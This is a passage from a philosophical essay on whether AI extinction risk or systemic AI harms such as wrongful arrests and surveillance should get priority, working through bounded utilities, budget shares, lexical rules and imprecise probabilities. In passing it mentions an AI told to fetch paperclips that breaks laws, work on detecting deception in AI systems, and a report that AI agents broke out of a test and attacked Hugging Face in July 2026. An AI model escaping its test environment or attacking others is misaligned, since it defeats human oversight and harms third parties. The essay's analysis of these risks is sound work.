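Such a limit has ugly consequences. Once a disaster has killed 100 million people, the deaths of the other 7.9 billion would not make it any worse, so she would have no reason to spend even a dollar to stop it from spreading. She should also prefer a gamble with a 99% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that nobody does to 100 million certain deaths, because the death of everyone counts as only 100 million deaths and the gamble's expected loss is therefore 99 million. Beckstead and Thomas point out that limits on how bad things can get lead to this kind of extreme risk seeking. They find such limits even less plausible than limits on how good things can get, partly because additional years of suffering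 don't seem to become any less bad.

A smoother limit avoids the sudden stop at 100 million. She could count d deaths as

100 million × (1 − e^(−d / 100 million))

so that each death counts slightly less than the one before and the total never passes 100 million. The break-even probability is then about 7.7%, almost as high as before. But 100 million deaths now count as 63 million and 8 billion count as practically 100 million, so killing the remaining 7.9 billion people is only about as bad as killing the first 46 million. It is hard to believe that anyone who thought about particular people would accept this.

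She also has to decide what the limit applies to. If it applies to everything bad that has ever happened, past wars and plagues have already used up some of it. New harms then matter less than they otherwise would, including the systemic harms she wants to put first. Beckstead and Thomas similarly object that, under an upper limit, the value of rescuing people from poverty today could depend on how well life went in remote galaxies long ago. If the limit is instead 100 million deaths per event, eighty disasters that each kill 100 million people count as 8 billion deaths in total, while one disaster that kills 8 billion counts as 100 million. Her priorities would then depend on whether historians would describe a chain of AI-driven disasters as one event or eighty.

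With the limit, she doesn't need a very low credence in extinction. She can put it at 5% and still rank systemic harms first, provided that she counts no outcome as worse than 160 million deaths. But she then has to defend the limit, and I expect most people would find a 0.1% credence easier to defend than the claim that the last 7.8 billion deaths don't matter.

Another way to stop tiny chances of enormous outcomes from dominating is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in 10,000. A skeptic who uses this rule to dismiss extinction openly commits to a credence below the threshold, so the rule doesn't help someone whose credence is 1%. That person might instead apply it to the chance that her own money prevents extinction. If a billion dollars removes a thousandth of a 1% risk, that chance is only one in 100,000, which is below the threshold. But if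 a thousand funders reasoned this way, they would together ignore a danger they could have removed. The rule also depends on how finely outcomes are described, since extinction could count as one outcome or as thousands of more detailed ones, each improbable enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the most extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. Their version still has a threshold, however, and among good outcomes, a chance just below it of gaining 10^80 lives is worth no more than a chance just above it of gaining one.

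### Limiting the share of a budget

The skeptic can limit the share of resources a problem receives without limiting its stakes. The break-even formula shows where the next dollar should go. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the whole budget would go to whichever problem ranked first. In practice, funders pay for the best projects first, so later dollars do less good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk or farm animal welfare would accomplish only about twice as much. When returns diminish this quickly, even a funder who ranks systemic harms first may want to spend some money on reducing extinction risk.

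The arithmetic is simplest with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good. Let x be the share that goes to extinction risk. If money is equally effective against both problems at the same level of spending, the funder wants to make

p × V × ln(x) + q × S × ln(1 − x)

as large as possible. At the best split, one more dollar does the same amount of good on either side, which means that p × V / x equals q × S / (1 − x). Rearranging gives

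x / (1 − x) = (p × V) / (q × S)

so she should divide the money in proportion to the expected size of the two harms. With the usual figures of 8 million and 8 billion deaths, a credence of 0.1% makes the two expected harms equal and each gets half the money. At 1%, extinction gets about 91%.

The table adds two variations. One assumes that Karnofsky's rate of return holds at every level of spending. The other keeps logarithmic returns but counts extinction as only 100 million deaths.

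| Credence in extinction | Share for extinction, logarithmic returns | Share if ten times the money does twice the good | Share with logarithmic returns and stakes limited to 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 96% | 11% |
| 10% | 99% | 99.9% | 56% |

Diminishing returns don't change which problem should get more money. If work on both problems is equally effective and extinction counts as the full 8 billion deaths, extinction should get more than half whenever the credence is above 0.1%, as the original formula implied. But diminishing returns do mean that the lower-ranked problem should still get some of the money. At a credence of 0.05%, systemic harms rank first, but extinction should get a third.

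A critic can also infer a probability from a budget share. With logarithmic returns, someone who says that extinction risk deserves 10% of the budget is acting as if the probability of extinction were about 0.011%, or one in 9,000. At Karnofsky's rate of return, the figure is about 0.02%. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, similarly deduces from donors' grants in different areas how much they must value one kind of good relative to another. So a skeptic who gives extinction risk a small share of the budget, instead of ranking it last, still implies a probability that the critic can question. It is more precise than the one implied by a ranking, but the two must agree on the returns before the critic can calculate it.

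Anyone inferring a funder's credence from her grants also has to know what other funders are spending. The shares in the table apply to total spending on the two problems. Suppose a skeptic thinks each problem should get half, and other funders already give two-thirds of the total to extinction risk. She should then give her whole budget to systemic harms, at least until the totals are even. Her grants would look like those of someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible, even though her credence is 0.1%.

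A skeptic might say that no single risk should take more than a tenth of the budget, whatever its probability, much as investors spread their money to avoid ruin. Karnofsky replies that an investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but a donor whose projects all fail has merely done no good, so she can take large risks for large expected benefits. A flat ceiling also becomes hard to defend as the danger grows. If the chance of extinction were 50%, few people would insist on keeping 90% of the money for other things. A skeptic who would raise the ceiling in that case has a switch point, and the critic can ask where it is.

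### Choosing among several catastrophes

A better argument against letting a single calculation decide how much to spend on preventing extinction is that society faces many dangers and lacks the resources to remove them all. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that judging each danger separately can lead to serious mistakes, even when every probability and cost is known.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that are certain to happen, each of which would halve consumption. Society would be willing to give up 40% of its consumption, now and later, to avert one of them, but only 60% to avert both. Suppose averting each one costs 35%. Either looks worthwhile by itself, because 40% is more than 35%. But going from 40% to 60% means giving up only a third of the consumption that remains, which is less than the 35% that averting the second would cost. The best policy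 is to avert one and live with the other.

Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also go wrong, because the danger that ranks first may have no place in the best overall plan. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society would be willing to give up half its consumption to avert the first of three catastrophes, and averting it would cost a third. For each of the other two, society would be willing to give up three-eighths, and averting it would cost a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better still, but the best choice is to avert the second and third and leave the first alone.

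This result helps the skeptic more than the examples suggest. Martin and Pindyck also find that many small catastrophes, each worth averting, can raise the standard a large one must meet to be worth averting. If surveillance, mass unemployment and democratic decline are problems of this kind, paying to deal with them leaves society poorer and less able to pay to prevent something bigger. The skeptic could then decline to fund an expensive program against extinction without thinking extinction especially unlikely.

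But the result depends on programs being expensive relative to the whole economy, either individually or together. Martin and Pindyck agree that when programs are few and small, society should follow the ordinary rule and fund every one whose benefits exceed its costs. Shulman and Thornley's package would spend at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance over a decade, far too little to make the United States noticeably poorer. The argument therefore matters little for research grants, but much more for a proposal to stop AI development, which could give up a large part of future growth.

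The best plan also depends on how strongly society dislikes large losses. Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven dangers, including a deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, using figures that they call rough. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should avert five of the seven but not the climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With a coefficient of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but leave bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes alone. If the coefficient is 1, so that utility is logarithmic, the ordinary rule works for every danger regardless of size. (This is an assumption about how much people value consumption, and has nothing to do with logarithmic returns to spending on a cause.)

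AI isn't among the seven catastrophes Martin and Pindyck consider, and extinction would be hard to add. They model every catastrophe as a fall in consumption, and convert deaths by treating the loss of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as losing the same share of consumption. At the levels of risk aversion they use, losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. Their model supports the skeptic's claim that catastrophes compete with one another, but it can't be used to rank extinction against the others.

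### Shares set by fairness

Under every limit discussed so far, the critic can still calculate what the skeptic's priorities imply about the probability of extinction. The critic can't do this if the skeptic divides the money by a rule that doesn't depend on that probability.

Karnofsky's essay is about one such approach, *worldview diversification*, which means putting substantial resources behind each of several worldviews that a funder finds plausible. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving. For example, some people think chickens matter nearly as much as humans, and others think most of the good we can do lies in the distant future. Karnofsky gives two main reasons why a funder who is unsure which worldview is right should not put all her resources behind her best guess.

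The first is an expected-value argument based on diminishing returns. In an example with ten worldviews, one is five times as good a guide as each of the others. A tenth of the budget achieves 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under any other. Because returns diminish, giving the best one the entire budget only doubles its total to 10 units, whereas an even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. On these figures, the even split does better as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. That is a problem for the skeptic, since even a 1% credence in extinction makes its expected toll ten times as large as that of systemic harms worth 8 million deaths.

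His second reason is fairness. Suppose people with different values could make a deal before finding out which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the causes that matter most to the others. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich person could give away 90% of her budget and still do half as much good for her own cause, while the others would gain a great deal. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets together and agree to split the winnings. Good Ventures planned to divide its money into buckets and imagine each bucket as a person with different values.

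Karnofsky's 2016 essay doesn't work out exact shares. His *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) proposes setting them by weighing the funder's credence in each worldview, the total value at stake according to that worldview, and fairness agreements between worldviews. Only the fairness agreements are independent of the dispute about extinction. The total value at stake depends on the size of the catastrophe, and if the worldviews disagree about facts, the funder's credence in them depends on its probability. The normal-technology view could count as a worldview in Karnofsky's sense, which includes beliefs about facts as well as values. If a funder gave it 90% of her money because she was 90% sure of it, one could again infer from her budget what she believed about AI.

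Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the *moral parliament* for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what she should do. To keep a bare majority from taking everything, Bostrom suggested that they negotiate as if each proposal's chance of passing were equal to its share of the votes. Suppose she gives 60% of her credence to maximizing expected value and 40% to a theory on which stopping injustice comes before preventing accidents. If the delegates agree to divide the budget by seats, 40% goes to systemic harms such as biased policing, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 10%. A critic could infer her credence in each theory from this budget, but not how likely she thinks extinction is.

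This rule breaks the link between priorities and probability, but only for a guaranteed minimum. It protects work on systemic harms from the expected-value delegates and work on extinction risk from the justice delegates. Work on extinction risk would come last only if nearly all the seats belonged to theories that give it little weight, and few theories do. A delegate who cares most about injustice still has reason to prevent 8 billion deaths, and more reason the likelier she thinks they are. She might well trade away some of her 40% if the risk were high enough.

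The approach did little to lower the priority of extinction risk in Open Philanthropy's own plans. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that at least half of its available capital go to work on the long-term future, and it thought reducing global catastrophic risks was among the most promising work of this kind. It also expected to keep substantial programs in policy and scientific research, for various practical reasons. A funder who followed this model could reserve a minimum share of funding for work on surveillance or democratic decline, however likely they thought extinction was, but would have trouble using the model to justify the claim that systemic harms are "far more important".

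A floor fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about research funding, where they welcome compromise. If their ranking called only for a floor, they could defend it without giving a probability of catastrophe.

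## Lexical rules: established harms before speculative ones

A lexical rule would make systemic harms "far more important" than extinction risk, which a guaranteed minimum of funding for them doesn't do. The rule works like a dictionary, which lists every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. If society must deal with established harms first, and no amount of speculative risk can outweigh them, the ranking stays the same whether extinction would mean losing 8 billion lives or 10^16. A skeptic could follow this rule while putting the chance of extinction at 5%, so a critic couldn't infer the skeptic's credence from her ranking.

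Moral philosophers have defended many such rules. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever good might come of it. Ronald Dworkin held that one must never infringe an individual's rights for the sake of general benefits to society. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) discusses a simpler example, the principle that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one innocent life.

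The skeptic could build on Dworkin's view. When the police arrest a man because facial recognition software mistook him for someone else, or a state uses AI to spy on its citizens, particular people lose something they have a right to. A speculative risk may turn out to have no victims. If society makes the man wait for a remedy while it spends money to reduce a danger that might not exist, it treats his rights as something to trade away.

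This argument covers only part of her list, because many job losses violate nobody's rights. It also works against her if a company knowingly exposes everyone to a chance of death, since people presumably have a right not to be killed. A lexical rule can also put catastrophe first. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses such a ranking to formulate a precautionary principle for severe environmental harms, such as catastrophic climate change. To put wrongful arrests ahead of extinction, the skeptic needs to explain why the difference between established and speculative harms matters so much.

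### What makes a risk speculative

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true value is zero and further observation or research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, a 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects that nobody can know how events will unfold. More observation probably won't resolve that, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as speculative.

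Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. The well-known story of an AI that turns all the world's resources into paperclips depends on people giving great power to a system that takes commands absurdly literally. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a system to fail much earlier. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Research can show whether this reasoning holds for the systems that companies build.

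They never say that established harms must always come before speculative ones. They want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty, and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. They justify their ranking by pointing to how people and organizations will use AI for their own ends, not by calling extinction speculative. The lexical rule is therefore only one possible use of their category of speculative risks, and it would not cover every route to extinction. For instance, they call the risk of bioweapons "real" and treat it as an existing danger that AI may add to.

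### Whether the distinction can support a rule

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a July 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls the distinction "incoherent". Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Simply extrapolating from one nuclear conflict in eighty years doesn't work either, because that estimate wouldn't change even if Vladimir Putin announced on television that he was starting a nuclear war.

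The spread of nuclear war forecasts doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A forecaster who says 16% and one who says 40% disagree about the size of the risk, but both think it is well above zero. With misalignment, people also disagree about whether there is any risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk depends on that disagreement and on whether research could resolve it, so a wide range of forecasts doesn't make nuclear war speculative.

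The AI Futures Project has a better argument. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of either nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at 0% or 100%. In both cases, an unknown fact could be decisive, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording allows for degrees too, since they say the uncertainty about nuclear war is "largely" of the kind that research can't resolve.

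A difference of degree can still help a government decide where more research is likely to be useful. But it can't easily support a lexical rule, which gives one group of risks absolute priority over another. If two risks differ only slightly in how much research could reveal about them, it would be strange for one to outweigh any amount of the other.

A risk's category also doesn't indicate its size. Suppose the assumptions behind a misalignment scenario have a 10% chance of being true, and catastrophe has a 50% chance if they are, so the overall chance is 5%. A second danger might also have a 5% chance, simply because events are unpredictable. If both would kill everyone, each implies 400 million expected deaths, but the rule would still give the second danger priority. It would even rank a one-in-a-million danger above the misalignment scenario, as long as everyone agreed that the smaller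 danger's probability was not zero.

Astronomers measured the asteroid YR4 again while it was still a speculative risk, without waiting for society to deal with its established harms. Those measurements were worth making early because they could settle whether the asteroid would hit Earth. If the answer had come slowly, engineers might have needed to plan a deflection mission while the risk was still speculative, because such missions take years to prepare. We might also need to act on AI risk while it is still speculative, because the most informative test of a dangerous system might be to build it.

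Some systemic harms are also speculative. The AI Futures Project points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, and that AI might even improve it. A consistent rule would put wrongful arrests, which have already happened, ahead of a loss of trust that may never happen. Some of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank above extinction would therefore have the same lower priority as extinction.

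### Priority when outcomes are uncertain

Even if the skeptic could sort every harm correctly, she would have to apply the rule without knowing what her money will achieve. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that lexical rules face serious problems when outcomes are uncertain. He considers three versions, in which the higher consideration takes priority whenever there is any chance of serving it, only when success is certain, or only when the chance is above some threshold.

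If any chance of achieving the higher-ranked goal is enough to trigger the rule, the rule will decide every choice. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that a great work of art outweighs any quantity of lesser benefits. Paying almost anyone to paint has some minute chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should give all charitable money to art and none to poverty relief. The skeptic has the same problem. Suppose she can spend a billion dollars either on lowering the chance of extinction from 50% to 40%, or on a program with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a single wrongful arrest. The first option would save 800 million lives on average, but the rule requires the second. Since there will always be another established harm that money might reduce, work on extinction would never get any funding.

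Someone who ranks established harms first could say that they take priority only until they fall to a tolerable level. But the choice of level would then settle most of the dispute. The AI Futures Project says that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. A critic could argue that established harms have therefore already been given priority, and the rule alone provides no way to judge whether the critic is right.

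If the rule applies only when success is certain, it will almost never apply, because no grant is sure to prevent a wrongful arrest. So she will probably want an exception for large risks, such as putting established harms first unless the chance of extinction is above 1%. The rule then sensibly puts extinction first when its chance is 50%. But 1% is now her switch point, so the critic can infer that her credence is no higher.

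The exception also means that a small change in a very uncertain estimate would overturn her whole ranking. At a credence of 0.9%, the risk of extinction amounts to 72 million expected deaths, and the rule would not let her spend a dollar on preventing them while that dollar could do anything about an established harm. At 1.1%, it would let her compare the two in the ordinary way.

### Fifty small pathways

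A threshold causes another problem when a danger has many possible causes. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for absolute moral prohibitions. In one of their cases, as Huemer describes it, a skier is endangering several people's lives, and someone who could stop him by killing him isn't sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose a rule permits the killing only if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%, and there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each killing separately but forbids doing both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 7.8%.

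The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose there are fifty independent ways in which AI could kill everyone, each with a 0.05% chance, and the skeptic ignores any pathway below 0.1%. She would ignore all fifty. Yet the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^50 ≈ 2.5%

which implies about 198 million expected deaths. Her threshold has hidden a total risk 25 times as large as the threshold itself.

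Whether this leads her to spend money badly depends on what the money can do. Suppose a billion dollars removes a thousandth of whichever problem it goes to, and systemic harms are as bad as 8 million deaths. Spending it on one pathway would save 4,000 lives on average, while spending it on systemic harms would save 8,000, so she would be right to turn down each narrow project. But a program that removed a thousandth of all fifty pathways, such as better methods for detecting deception in AI systems, would save about 198,000, and she would wrongly reject it if she assessed it pathway by pathway.

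She might reply that the pathways aren't independent. If all fifty require a superintelligence that may never be built, they are correlated to some extent, and the total will be lower than 2.5%. That is a fair objection to the arithmetic, but she can make it only by estimating the total, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

The obvious repair is to apply the threshold to the total risk. Huemer finds that a similar repair leads to absurd results in criminal trials. Suppose the courts' total risk of punishing an innocent person may never exceed 5%, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.005%. Over a million convictions, they would still expect to punish about fifty innocent people, so the rule would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. If each juror counted only her own past verdicts, a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence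 would need stronger proof in her next trial than a new juror would.

The skeptic would face similarly awkward choices about what to add up. Her answer would depend on the period she chose and on whether she included nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which might take the total over the threshold before she had counted AI. The most natural choice is probably to add up the routes by which AI could cause extinction within a fixed period. That solves the problem of the fifty pathways, but it brings back a single switch point for extinction risk.

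Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds in a different way. They argue that moral constraints protect individuals, and that a group has no separate claim. On this view, it doesn't matter that a court system is almost certain to punish somebody innocent, provided the risk to each defendant is small enough.

Huemer tests this idea with a rule that no individual may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death. A soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, and killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule permits destroying a city but not shooting the man.

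The individual version doesn't help the skeptic, because all fifty pathways threaten the same people, whereas different criminal trials put different defendants at risk. If the total chance of extinction is 2.5%, every person alive faces a 2.5% chance of dying from it. A rule that protected individuals from risks above 1% would therefore require society to act.

### Narrower rules

The skeptic could instead set the threshold by evidence, treating a harm as established once people have documented how it happens and whom it hurts. A critic couldn't infer a probability from this threshold, because a danger can seem fairly likely before anyone has documented it. The skeptic could also answer the 50% case by arguing that nobody could reasonably be that confident of extinction without strong evidence, and that strong evidence would make the risk an established one.

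This is probably her best reply, but it partly brings back the original commitment. If a high credence requires evidence that doesn't yet exist, she must think credence in extinction should be fairly low for now, unless she denies that anyone can give it a number. She would also have to exempt research from the rule, or nobody would gather the evidence that could establish a new risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome that exemption. But research on whether AI could escape human control would then compete for money with work on established harms, and the rule wouldn't determine how to divide it.

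Waiting for documentation can also be dangerous. The AI Futures Project recalls a March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about COVID. One extrapolated from how quickly the virus was spreading, while the other noted that very bad outcomes are rare and that predicting a pandemic required several unproven assumptions. Anyone following a rule based on documented harm would have sided with the second school. The group acknowledges that other alarms were false, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910, and a fair test of the rule would have to count those too. With extinction, though, society could never document the full harm and then respond.

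A different kind of threshold works better for many small risks. Smith, who is trying to model lexical priority rather than defend it, proposes measuring a risk by how abnormal the outcome would be, or how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need a special explanation, such as a sudden loss of consciousness. On his view, someone deciding whether to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache could therefore ignore that possibility. But someone who had to pick a painkiller at random from ten million pills, one of them poisoned, couldn't ignore the poison, because picking that pill would need no more explanation than picking any other.

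Abnormality doesn't add up across pathways as probability does. An outcome that could happen in fifty ways is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them, so a skeptic who may ignore each pathway may also ignore all fifty. This makes her rule consistent, but the chance of extinction is still 2.5%, and it is hard to see why 198 million expected deaths should be ignored because each pathway would need some explanation. Her judgment of what is abnormal may also have to change. A loss of control needs less explanation now that AI agents have broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, as they did in July 2026, although extinction would still need a great deal.

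A rule that applies only to state coercion is easier to defend. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A skeptic could make this absolute, so that no speculative risk would justify licensing or a ban on open models, however high the stakes. She could then oppose both policies while putting the chance of extinction at 5%. She would need to answer the AI Futures Project's question of whether measures to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would meet the same standard. Most people would also want an exception if the chance of extinction reached 50%. The rule's main limitation is that it restricts what governments may do without ranking harms, so a government could obey it and still spend more on preventing extinction than on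 reducing inequality.

Huemer recommends giving up infinite weights. If a consideration has weight W when it certainly applies, it has weight p × W when it applies with probability p. Justice and individual rights can still have large finite weights. A skeptic who thinks established wrongs matter fifty times as much as the damage they do could raise her break-even probability from 0.1% to 5%. She would have to defend the factor of fifty, and if her credence in extinction were above 5%, she would still have to put extinction first.

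## Imprecise probabilities: ranges instead of single numbers

Giving established wrongs a large finite weight raises the skeptic's break-even probability, but she still needs a credence in extinction to compare with it. Published estimates run from one in five million to well above 10%, and she might say the evidence is too thin for her to settle on one figure. Suppose she represents her belief by the range from 0.001% to 10%. The usual break-even probability of 0.1% falls inside that range, so the critic can't point to a single credence of hers that conflicts with her ranking.

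### Reasons to hold a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects such ranges but gives one of the best examples of their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on what such people carry, and the case has no symmetry that would suggest a figure. An answer of 54% or 18% would be arbitrary. A range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better. Thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

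Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers Elga argues against, held that someone can decline to give a number after "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary. James Joyce added that a single number can't show how much evidence lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. A person who must give a single number for heads will probably say 50% for both. A set of probabilities can represent the first belief as exactly 50% and the second as anything from 0 to 100%. Defenders of single numbers reply that the two beliefs already differ, because one more toss would barely change the first but would change the second a lot. That is true, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet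 on the first coin.

Extinction by AI is more like the bag than like either coin. Even when a danger has plenty of data, the chance that it causes extinction can be very uncertain. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses terrorism as an example. The death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years follow a clear statistical pattern, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next fifty years. Titotal warns against taking this figure very seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and has to be extended over seven more, and a slight change in its shape could make the result a thousand times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and we would learn little from records of today's systems about the future ones that people fear.

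In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that deep uncertainty affects nearly every attempt to do good. He compares two charities. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation can do as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on a special experience for one seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation does more direct good per dollar, but the indirect effects are harder to compare. Saving children may raise or lower the future population, and a larger population could strain the environment or speed up innovation. Any of these effects might slightly change the chance of human extinction, and for someone who counts future generations, that change could outweigh all the direct benefits. Philosophers call this predicament *cluelessness*. Mogensen thinks a reasonable set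 of probabilities would include some on which Make-A-Wish does more good, though he admits he can't prove this.

### Being unsure which number is right

A range can also mean that a person thinks there is a correct probability somewhere between, say, 0.001% and 10%, but is unsure where. She can then say how likely she thinks each part of the range is, and she must take an average weighted by those likelihoods to calculate expected value.

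Suppose she thinks the correct figure is as likely to be between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.01% and 0.1%, and so on up to 10%. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. Half of it lies below 0.1%, which is therefore the median. The mean of a log-uniform distribution from a to b is

(b − a) / ln(b / a)

which here is (0.1 − 0.00001) / ln(10,000), or about 1.1%. Expected value uses the mean. If money would remove the same share of the risk whatever the correct figure is, she should spend it exactly as if she were sure that the chance of extinction was 1.1%, which implies about 87 million expected deaths. So she should put extinction first, even though she thinks the correct figure is as likely as not to be below the break-even probability.

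About 90% of the mean comes from the top quarter of the distribution, between 1% and 10%, so adding more very low possibilities changes it little. If the range started at one in a billion, she would be 75% sure that the correct figure was below 0.1%, but the mean would still be about 0.5%. To bring the mean down to 0.1% with the original lower end, she would have to rule out every figure above about 0.65%. Spreads this wide are realistic because, as titotal notes, multiplying several uncertain estimates tends to scatter the results over many orders of magnitude. A skeptic can therefore be right that the risk is probably tiny but still be wrong to rank systemic harms first.

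Levi and the statistician Peter Walley distinguished this kind of uncertainty from imprecise belief, in which there is no correct number to find. The online essay *Should you go with your best guess?* says that having imprecise beliefs means suspending judgment, not just distrusting exact figures. Another post, *a note against the maximality rule*, describes someone who puts the chance that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk at 45% to 65%. She doesn't have to say how likely each figure in the range is. If she did say, she could combine the figures into a single probability.

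A skeptic whose belief is imprecise in this sense has no mean, of 1.1% or any other value, because she doesn't weight the probabilities in her range. But if she also says that 10% is far-fetched and 0.01% is much more plausible, she has started to weight them, and the critic can ask her for the average.

### What the decision rules allow

Someone with a set of probabilities can't simply maximize expected value, because the best option may depend on which probability in the set they use. Suppose again that a billion dollars would remove a thousandth of either problem. Spending it on systemic harms prevents the equivalent of 8,000 deaths. Spending it on extinction risk prevents 80 expected deaths if the chance of extinction is 0.001%, and 800,000 if the chance is 10%.

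Mogensen prefers, but doesn't insist on, a rule called *maximality*. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the set, and a person may choose any option that no other option beats in this way. Work on systemic harms has the higher expected value at probabilities below 0.1%, and work on extinction does at probabilities above it. Neither is better under the rule, so the skeptic may choose either.

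*E-admissibility*, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set. Like maximality, it allows her to choose either option, and the two rules can disagree only when there are more than two. Suppose she could also split the billion evenly between the two causes, losing a tenth to overheads. The split never has the highest expected value, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it, because the split beats systemic work alone when the chance of extinction is 10% and beats extinction work alone when the chance is 0.001%.

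A more cautious rule, *Γ-maxmin*, ranks options by their worst expected value. Whichever problem she spends the money on, the worst case is a 10% chance of extinction. Expected deaths from both problems then total about 808.0 million if she funds work on systemic harms and 807.2 million if she funds work on extinction. She must therefore put extinction first, and the same holds whenever the top of her range is above 0.1%. The rule applies to the whole outcome, including the deaths that neither grant prevents. If she compared only the deaths that each grant prevents, she would put systemic harms first, because the lowest figure is 80 for extinction work and 8,000 for systemic work. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit this much pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

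A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives some weight to the worst expected value and the rest to the best. If the worst gets a weight of α, the skeptic acts as if the chance of extinction were

α × 10% + (1 − α) × 0.001%

This is below 0.1% only if α is less than about 1%, so she would have to give more than about 99% of the weight to the optimistic end of her range. With equal weights, she would act as if the chance were 5%. Elga criticizes a similar rule, which uses the midpoint of the range, because it is strange to say that the evidence supports an exact price for a bet but no exact probability. The skeptic would have the same problem, because once she chose a weight, the critic could calculate the probability she was acting on and ask her to defend it.

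| Rule | Result for a range of 0.001% to 10% | When systemic harms must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either may come first | Whole range is below 0.1% |
| E-admissibility | Either may come first | Whole range is below 0.1% |
| Worst expected value | Extinction comes first | Whole range is below 0.1% |
| Hurwicz | Extinction comes first unless the pessimistic end gets less than about 1% of the weight | Weighted figure is below 0.1% |

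### Permission to choose and reasons to rank

Maximality gives the skeptic a defense. If she funds work on systemic harms, the critic can infer only that her set includes some probability no higher than 0.1%. She doesn't have to believe that the risk is that low, only that the evidence doesn't rule it out, and many people who worry about extinction would agree that it doesn't.

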